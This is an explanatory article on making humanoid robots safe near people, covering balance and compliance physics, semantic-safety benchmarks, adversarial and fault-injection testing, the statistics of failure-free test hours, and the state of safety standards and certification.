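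Gears add to the problem because the arm has to drive the motor backwards to yield. The rotor's inertia, as felt at the joint, grows with the square of the gear ratio. A rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² behind a 50:1 gear feels like 0.25 kg·m², about half as much as the whole arm in the example. Lower gear ratios make an arm easier to push away but require a larger motor to lift the same load.

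In the legs, balance sets a minimum stiffness. A body that leans by a small angle θ above its ankles experiences a tipping moment of about mgz₀θ. If the ankles behave as springs with fixed target angles, they can hold the robot up only if

$$K_{\text{ankle}}>m g z_0=70\times9.81\times0.9\approx 620\ \text{N·m/rad}$$

for both ankles together. With softer ankles, the robot tips over without being touched, unless the balance controller keeps moving the targets. Designers therefore have more freedom to soften the arms than the legs.

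Soft arms can also help with balance. If someone pushes on a stiff hand with 100 N at a height of 1.2 m, the robot has to shift its centre of pressure by 17 cm to compensate, which is further than its toes reach. If the arm gives way at 60 N, a shift of 10 cm is enough. But a robot that catches itself against a wall needs a firm arm to push back hard enough, and that force could injure a bystander. The software would have to recognise within a fraction of a second whether the hand is about to touch a wall or a person.

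### Harm without force

A robot that walks steadily up to a child and slowly holds out a hot pan satisfies every condition discussed so far. It keeps its balance, collides with nobody, and exerts no force on the child. The danger arises because the pan has just come off the stove and the person reaching for it is four years old, and neither fact appears in the robot's equations.

Researchers call protection against such harm "semantic safety", because it depends on what objects and situations mean. A designer could write a rule about pans, but would then need others for knives, bleach, plastic bags and a blanket over a baby's face. The reasoning model at the top of the control software is the layer that can judge such cases, because it has learned about them from text and images.

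Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests this kind of judgement. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They used hospital injury reports and real images to generate undesirable situations, then compared models' verdicts with those of people. They also gave the models "constitutions", or lists of rules. A model had drafted some of these and then amended them in response to difficult cases. With the best generated constitution, agreement with human judgements reached 84.3%, higher than with human-written rules or no rules.

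About one verdict in six was therefore wrong by the human standard. A robot would not hurt people at that rate, because the benchmark concentrates on difficult situations and some errors are needless refusals. But a household robot makes such judgements all day, and this error rate is far higher than the failure rates engineers accept for a stop button.

Judging a written description is also easier than noticing danger in time. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) therefore turned injury reports into generated images and videos in which a safe scene becomes unsafe. They tested whether models recognised the risk and called for an intervention. They also trained models to reason about the limits of a particular robot, such as the heaviest load it may lift. Google DeepMind reported in September 2025 that its reasoning model Gemini Robotics-ER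 1.5 scored best on the updated benchmark, and that reasoning before answering helped.

Newer models will probably score higher, but the model will still have to make the judgement. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, released in 2026, still relies on lower-level controllers for physical safety. A filter or a safety PLC may catch an error about distance, but no lower layer will catch one about the pan's heat or a person's age, because none of them represents either. Even when the model judges correctly, the task policy can act wrongly, for instance by offering the pan to the nearest hand when the instruction was to put it on the counter.

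Engineers can turn some of these judgements into measurements. An ordinary camera may not distinguish a hot pan from a cold one, but a temperature sensor in the robot's palm can, and a simple rule can then stop the robot from handing over anything above a set temperature. The rule needs no language model and would work even if the robot mistook the child for an adult. It would not stop the robot from handing over a kitchen knife, or from giving a biscuit containing nuts to a child who is allergic to them.

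## Testing and certification before work near people

A maker that wants its humanoid to work near people needs evidence of how often the robot falls, hits someone or fails to stop. Testing usually starts in simulation, where a fall does no damage, and ends with real robots working behind barriers. Each stage can reveal failures that did not appear in earlier ones. But test results alone give much weaker evidence about rare failures than functional safety requires, so certifiers also examine the robot's design.

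### Simulated floors, loads and pushes

Agility Robotics tests Digit's balance in simulated versions of its customers' buildings. According to NVIDIA, which supplies the simulator, Agility's engineers script thousands of scenarios that vary aisle width, floor friction, lighting and shoves. The basic measurement is the share of scenarios in which the robot stays on its feet. NVIDIA's account does not give this figure for Digit.

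*RecoverFormer* (2026) reports recovery rates for a learned policy on a simulated Unitree G1. The robot received 0.1 s pushes of 50 to 300 N from eight directions, with 200 trials per force. It recovered in every trial at up to 100 N and in more than 68% of trials at 250 to 300 N. Even 200 recoveries in 200 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1.5%.

These results also depend on what counts as a recovery. The robot had to stay within 45° of upright and stand steadily again within 10 s. If a rigid robot 1.27 m tall leans by 44°, its head is almost 0.9 m to one side of its feet, far enough to hit a bystander, but the trial can still count as a success. A test meant to protect people would also have to record how much space the robot swept through and how fast its hands and feet moved.

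Even thousands of scenarios cover only a small fraction of possible situations. If friction, slope, load weight, load position, push force and push direction each take ten values, there are a million combinations, and 5,000 scenarios cover 0.5% of them. A random sample of that size gives a good estimate of the average result but can easily miss a rare, dangerous combination. The simulation may also not match the real robot's behaviour. Digit's early policies, for example, walked well in simulation but slid around on a real floor.

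### Searching for inputs that cause a fall

A computer can also search for dangerous combinations. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a second neural network, the adversary, to make a learned walking controller fail. They used ANYmal, a four-legged robot, so their figures do not apply directly to humanoids.

The adversary observes the robot's state and chooses a disturbance at every control step. It learns by reinforcement learning, with the objective

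$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}+r^{\text{aux}}_t\big)\Big]-\lambda\prod_i\lVert\theta_i\rVert_\infty$$

The first term subtracts one point from the adversary's score for every step before the robot fails. The auxiliary reward r^aux adds points for tilting the robot, shaking it or driving its motors past their torque limits, which guides the search before the first fall. The last term limits the weights θ_i in each layer of the network so that the disturbances change smoothly. Without it, the adversary switched abruptly between extremes, which real sensor errors and pushes rarely do.

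Training the adversary on the reverse of the controller's own reward did not work. That reward was mostly for following the commanded speed, so the adversary learned to make the robot walk badly rather than fall.

Shi and colleagues first compared the adversary with four standard push tests on a basic controller, using forces of up to 100 N along each horizontal axis. The standard tests caused no falls in 1,000 trials. The adversary, within the same force limits, made the robot fall every time. A thousand trials without a fall would normally suggest a failure rate below 0.3%, but that figure applies only to pushes chosen the same way as those in the test.

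Only three of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics managed to topple the simulated robot in the five minutes each was given. They used joysticks to control the pushes and part of the walking command. The three successful volunteers' pushes took between 4 and 11.5 s on average to bring the robot down, while an adversary restricted to similar information and reaction speed took 1.4 s.

The researchers then attacked a much more robust controller, which had been part of a winning entry in a robotics competition held underground. They used three kinds of disturbance: misleading walking commands, errors of up to 3° in the robot's estimate of its own tilt, and forces of up to 15 N on its feet. None caused a fall alone, but any two together did. Tests that vary one factor at a time would have missed this weakness.

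The attack also worked on a real ANYmal using only false commands and tilt errors. As in the simulation, the robot lost its balance when the tilt errors could reach 3°, but not when they were limited to 2°. On flat indoor ground, the robot's actual tilt estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3°. But real errors would rarely occur in the worst possible order, so the search shows that a fall can happen, not how often it will.

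Engineers can use the failures they find as training data, but this may fix only the weakness they tested. When the researchers retrained the basic controller against an adversary that could push to only one side, a new adversary made the robot fall by pushing to the other side. By contrast, the retrained robust controller withstood new adversaries with tilt errors of up to 5°, and its walking accuracy hardly changed.

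An adversarial search tends to settle on a single way of making the robot fail. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) describes a search that instead collects terrains that cause different types of failure, tested on simulated two-legged and four-legged robots. A search that finds no failures is hard to interpret, because the robot may be robust or the search may be too weak to expose its faults. *On the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing of Robots* (2022) points out that claims of success for such methods rest mostly on intuition and observation, and that many of the methods cannot be compared fairly.

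### Injected faults

The tests so far mostly assume that the robot's hardware works. In fault injection, testers break something on purpose and watch what the robot does. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) presents a simulation tool that can shut down or loosen a joint, add noise or a slowly growing error to a sensor, disable a gripper, or delay the robot's commands. Each fault has four levels of severity.

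In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) corrupted the sensor readings of a learned walking policy on a simulated four-legged Unitree Go2. The robot walked successfully in 259 of 640 trials. An external monitor that diagnosed and repaired the faulty readings during the walk raised the number of successes to 382, and a version that made its diagnosis offline reached 429. The monitor raised no false alarms in 64 trials without a fault.

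The researchers also tested a monitor built with a different method. It predicted the policy's normal actions about as well as the first monitor did, but its repairs brought no detectable improvement. A monitor's accuracy on a healthy robot is therefore poor evidence of how much it will help a faulty one. The failure rates do not apply to real robots, because the researchers chose the faults and partly screened them beforehand.

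Short faults may be easier to survive. The four-legged robot in *SafeMind* did not fail in any of 200 trials in which its perception dropped out for 300 ms. This result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5% per dropout. At that rate, a robot with one dropout a day would fail about every two months.

Testers cannot try every fault. A G1 has 29 joints, so two motor faults and two sensor faults per joint, each at four levels of severity, give 464 single faults and more than 100,000 pairs. Timing also matters, because a knee motor that fails mid-step is more dangerous than one that fails while the robot stands on both feet.

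Simulated faults also need checking on hardware. *EAST* (2026), which injects faults into simulated robot arms and their policies, notes that contact forces, sensing, controller timing and the consequences of a failure can all differ on a real machine. Ding and colleagues ran such a check on a real G1, which came to a standstill each of the twelve times they cut its link.

### Pushes on real hardware

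Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM said in Robotics 24/7's *ASTM Committee F45 on Robotics completes spring meetings* that the most common way to test legged robots is to push them with a hockey stick. One tester may push harder than another, so the results can't be compared.

Measuring the force solves only part of this problem. *Hold Before You Step* (2026) reports a test in which a real humanoid was pushed by hand through a force sensor, with each push meant to last two seconds. The robot held its position in 19 of 38 attempts. With part of its controller disabled, it failed to keep both feet loaded in all 23 attempts. The paper classes the test as inconclusive because the length of each push depended on how the robot responded.

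Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, used a machine instead. The device, which researchers had already used to study injuries and test helmets, drives a 6.4 kg ram in a straight line with compressed air. The ram's top speed differed by less than 0.1 m/s from the value the operator set. It hit a Digit from the front at a height of 99 cm while the robot walked on the spot.

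Weng and colleagues delivered 36 impacts to Digit running three controllers. The best controller withstood an impact with a momentum of 26 kg·m/s, about the same as a straight punch by an Olympic boxer. As in van Marum and colleagues' tests, a harder impact did not always have a worse outcome, which Weng and colleagues attribute to the complex feedback in the controllers. The test also provides little evidence about rare falls, because each controller received an average of only twelve impacts, spread over different strengths.

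Another repeatable method is to pull the robot with a weight on a rope, which Van Marum and colleagues proposed as a standard test for comparing controllers of any kind. A trial succeeds if the robot does not fall. The researchers suggest that later versions could also record how far the robot moved and how long it took to recover. These measurements matter for safety because a robot that lunges a metre to one side could hit someone and still pass the present test.

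### Published methods and the IEEE study group's proposals

In 2025, Prather and Keller found no published standard test methods written specifically for humanoids. ISO 18646-5, published in July 2026, now describes how to measure the locomotion of service robots with two, four or more legs (ISO, 2026). Users choose which aspects of performance to test. ISO states that the standard is not intended for verifying safety requirements.

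ISO/TR 23482-1, an older technical report (ISO, 2020), contains safety tests for personal care robots. They include braking, turning on slopes, climbing and descending steps, crossing gaps, moving on slippery surfaces and losing the link to a remote control. When ISO published the report, it warned that few people had tried the methods and that laboratories had been unable to run formal comparisons.

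A test's result can depend on its conditions. The report calls for a test floor with a friction coefficient of 0.75 to 1.0 unless the maker specifies otherwise. The robot in the earlier example needed at least 0.44 to recover from a push with one long step. It could therefore pass on the test floor but slip on a smoother one, and the tester might miss this without also running the separate slippery-floor test.

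ASTM has been working on a push test since June 2023. Its proposal, *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023), lists Bowen Weng, who led the impactor study, as the technical contact. ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems* shows that this proposal is the subcommittee's only project and that the subcommittee has no published standards.

The report by Prather and Keller proposes a broader set of six tests for a robot that picks up, carries and puts down simple loads in a factory.

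| Proposed test | What the robot does | Examples of measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Static balance | Holds a pose on flat, sloping or uneven ground while something pushes or pulls it | Largest force withstood, sway, recovery time |
| Dynamic walking | Walks over different terrain and around obstacles | Speed, variation in steps, stumbles and falls |
| Load carrying | Carries loads of different weight, size and balance | Largest load, stability margin, fall rate |
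| Manipulation | Picks, places or assembles objects while keeping its balance | Accuracy, stability margin, forces |
| Fall recovery | Falls or loses its balance and tries to reach a safe state | Success rate, impact forces, final pose |
| Human interaction | Hands over an object or guides a person | Contact forces, stability margin, people's ratings of comfort and safety |

These tests cover more than whether the robot stays upright. The fall test, for instance, measures how hard it lands. Prather and Keller also suggest testing whether a robot can fall in a chosen direction, which would let testers check a claim that it falls away from people.

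The proposal does not yet set pass marks. Prather and Keller expect these to depend on the application, so a robot in a public place would need better stability than one that rarely meets anyone except trained staff. They also acknowledge that nobody has proved that good results in a fixed set of tests carry over to real work, and that there are too many combinations of tasks and conditions to write a test for each.

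Prather and Keller therefore recommend measuring the robot's stability during normal work as well. For example, a monitor could track the distance between the capture point and the edge of the support polygon, and switch the robot to a more cautious mode when that distance shrinks. Most existing measures describe only the robot's current stability. Prather and Keller want future ones to predict whether a planned movement will make the robot unstable.

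### Supervised work behind barriers

The next stage is real work at a customer's site, with barriers around the robot and staff who can stop it. The maker can count falls, dropped loads, unplanned stops and human interventions per hour. This stage can also expose problems that the earlier tests didn't include, such as worn parts, dusty sensors and unreliable wireless links.

According to Claims Journal, Agility was operating its Digit robots in nine customer facilities by September 2026. The article does not give a fall rate for the robots' 65,000 hours of work. A useful rate would have to count both falls and the times a supervisor stopped a robot just before it fell, since later there may be nobody close enough to do that.

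A plexiglass wall prevents people from bumping into Digit, reaching across its path or kneeling beside it, which are the situations that matter most for work near people. Hours of operation behind the wall can therefore show how reliably Digit handles containers and stays on its feet in a work cell. They provide almost no evidence of how often it would fail to notice a person, or how well it would keep its balance with a person in the way.

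### What test hours can show

Suppose a robot has dangerous failures at a constant average rate of λ per hour, independently of one another. The probability that it gets through n hours without one is e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a run without failures would happen only 5% of the time:

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The last column below gives the time a fleet of 500 robots would need if each worked 20 hours a day.

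| Hours without a failure | 95% upper limit per hour | Time for 500 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.5 days |
| 300,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 30 days |
| 3 million | 10⁻⁶ | 300 days |
| 30 million | 10⁻⁷ | about 8 years |

Digit's 65,000 hours could therefore show, at best, a failure rate below about 5 in 100,000 per hour, which is well short of Performance Level d. Showing that level takes 3 million hours without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one.

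Even a robot that just meets the target will probably fail such a test. If its true rate is exactly one failure per million hours, it has a 5% chance of completing 3 million hours without a failure. It would have to be ten times as reliable as the target to have about a three in four chance of passing.

The calculation also assumes that the robot and its working conditions stay the same. A software update can break this assumption. Retraining a neural network to fix one problem may change its response to unrelated situations. An update can also affect other components. Meng and colleagues, for example, had to retrain their fall predictor for a new walking controller.

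With a fleet of 500 robots, a maker that updates its balance controller once a month would collect 300,000 hours on each version. This could at best show a rate below one in 100,000 per hour. Hours from earlier versions may still count as evidence, but the maker would have to show that the new version's safety-related behaviour is the same. Evidence about a separate safety PLC stays valid as long as updates do not affect the PLC, which is a practical reason to keep protective functions separate from software that changes often.

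### Why certifiers examine the design

A certifier who knows how a protective function is built can draw conclusions that test hours alone would not support. For example, a robot that people approach ten times an hour needs a detector that misses at most one approach in ten million, as calculated earlier. Showing this by testing alone would take about 30 million approaches without a miss.

Now suppose the robot has two detectors, and either one can stop it. If their errors are independent, each may miss one approach in about 3,200, because

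$$\frac{1}{3{,}200}\times\frac{1}{3{,}200}\approx\frac{1}{10\ \text{million}}$$

About 9,500 approaches without a miss would show this for each detector. But the calculation holds only if the detectors' misses are independent. If 1% of one detector's misses have a cause that also blinds the other, such as a failure in a shared power supply or a cloud of steam, the robot misses at least one approach in 320,000, about 30 times the permitted rate. Testers would probably not see such a rare event, but an engineer studying the wiring and sensors may find the shared cause.

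Certifiers of conventional industrial robots already combine failure rates with design requirements. Prather and Keller explain that ISO 10218 typically requires Performance Level d together with a specified hardware structure for the most important safety functions. An alternative route requires hardware that can tolerate one fault. Certifiers also look at how the developers wrote and checked the software, because a programming error causes a failure every time the triggering conditions arise, rather than at random like a worn-out switch.

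Prather and Keller argue that a success rate under stated conditions describes balance better than a number of failures per hour, because the chance of recovering from a push depends on the push, the floor and the robot's posture. A robot can also fall even when every component works as designed, for instance because its policy never learned to handle a loose mat. Makers of self-driving cars analyse such weaknesses under a separate standard, ISO 21448, and Prather and Keller recommend a similar analysis for humanoids.

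Examining the design also has limits, because an engineer can trace a stop signal through a safety PLC but can't trace a balance decision through a neural network in the same way. The certifier may then need to rely on a simpler component that limits or replaces the network, on extensive testing, or on keeping people further away.

### Safety standards and the gaps between them

No published international safety standard yet covers industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. The proposal for ISO 25785-1, which the British trade association MTA circulated for comment in 2025, explains why three closely related standards do not cover these robots. Prather and Keller add to this list an American standard that comes closer to covering them.

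| Standard | What it covers | What is missing for a humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Risks that arise because the robot moves around |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Robots with actively controlled stability are outside its scope |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | Industrial workplaces; specific requirements for robots that balance themselves |
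| ANSI/RIA R15.08-1 | Industrial mobile robots in the US | Does not exclude legged robots, but considers tipping only from a load that is too heavy or too far out |

ISO 13482 requires designers to minimise the risk of a robot overturning or falling, but for details it refers to stability tests for wheelchairs, which do not step or shift their weight to stay upright. Prather and Keller warn against picking suitable clauses "à la carte" from several safety standards, because each set of requirements rests on assumptions about the machine.

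ISO 25785-1 is meant to close the gap for industry. ISO lists it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning consultation has begun. National standards bodies must still approve the draft in a wider vote before ISO can publish it. The standard ISO is preparing for other industrial mobile robots excludes self-balancing machines because ISO 25785-1 will cover them.

ISO 25785-1 covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not apply to a humanoid in a home, a shop or an amusement park. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely, and the hazards of handling dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal. A planned second part will cover the installation of robots for particular tasks. Until that part is published, a maker could follow the first part and still lack specific rules for the aisle, the shelves and the people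 around the robot.

China is planning broader rules. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan that covers test methods and safety governance and has a target date of 2028. On 2 December 2026, the industry ministry announced a consultation on whether to develop mandatory national standards for humanoids, including separate standards for mechanical and electrical safety, according to 新华网's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026). These standards are still only planned, so makers do not yet have requirements to test against.

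#### The EU Machinery Regulation

Most ISO standards are voluntary, but the EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is law. It replaces the Machinery Directive in January 2027, and a maker that sells a humanoid in the EU after that must show that the robot meets the regulation's safety requirements. Makers of many machines may do this assessment themselves, but an outside body must assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is debatable whether this includes a detector that stops learning before the robot goes on sale.

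Once the EU has listed a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements it covers. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* shows that European standards bodies began adopting ISO 25785-1 in January 2026. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) project page, *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* (2026), links the future standard to the regulation but does not mark it as harmonised.

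The international text is still at committee stage, so the regulation will almost certainly take effect before makers of humanoids can use this route. They can still sell their robots, but they have to justify their safety measures individually, for example with a risk assessment and the parts of existing standards that apply.

#### AI in protective functions

The established functional safety standards were written for components whose behaviour engineers can specify in full, so it is unclear how they apply to a robot that uses a neural network to detect people. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are developing a technical specification on AI in functional safety, ISO/IEC TS 22440. In June 2026, NVIDIA still described it as upcoming. An existing technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, covers the same subject.

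Agility Robotics contributes to the new specification and wants it to reflect the company's two principles, which are to measure a detector's performance and to check it again after deployment. Neither principle sets an acceptable miss rate, so a certifier still needs a target rate for the particular robot and evidence that the detector meets it.

### Inspection, certification and a maker's own claim

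A maker can call its robot safe based on its own tests. An inspection goes further, because inspectors check a product or design against stated requirements and report what they find. A certification body reviews the evidence and formally attests that a defined product or function meets a particular standard. Buyers need to know which of these was done, and for which part and software version of the robot.

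At a robot maker's request, NVIDIA's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab checks whether the maker has correctly built NVIDIA's safety hardware and software into its product, and whether the product meets requirements for AI safety and cybersecurity. The American accreditation body ANAB has accredited the lab under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. If the product passes, the lab issues an inspection certificate and a report. This certificate does not certify the complete robot. The maker takes the certificate to a separate agency, such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, for the final certification.

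This division of work can save time because the agency does not have to assess NVIDIA's components from scratch for every robot. It also means that NVIDIA inspects the use of products it sells, while leading the development of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The accreditation provides some outside control, but the agency's decision carries more weight because the agency does not supply the platform.

Agility uses the laboratory to inspect Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity against functional safety standards and ISO/IEC TR 5469. The inspection can show that the person detector and the stop signal run on suitable hardware and respond properly to faults, but it does not measure how often Digit falls while stopping. Certifying the complete function would also require that evidence, which ISO 18646-5, the new test standard for legged robots, is not intended to provide.

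Agility claims that Digit 5 can work safely near people without barriers, but no agency has yet certified the robot for this.
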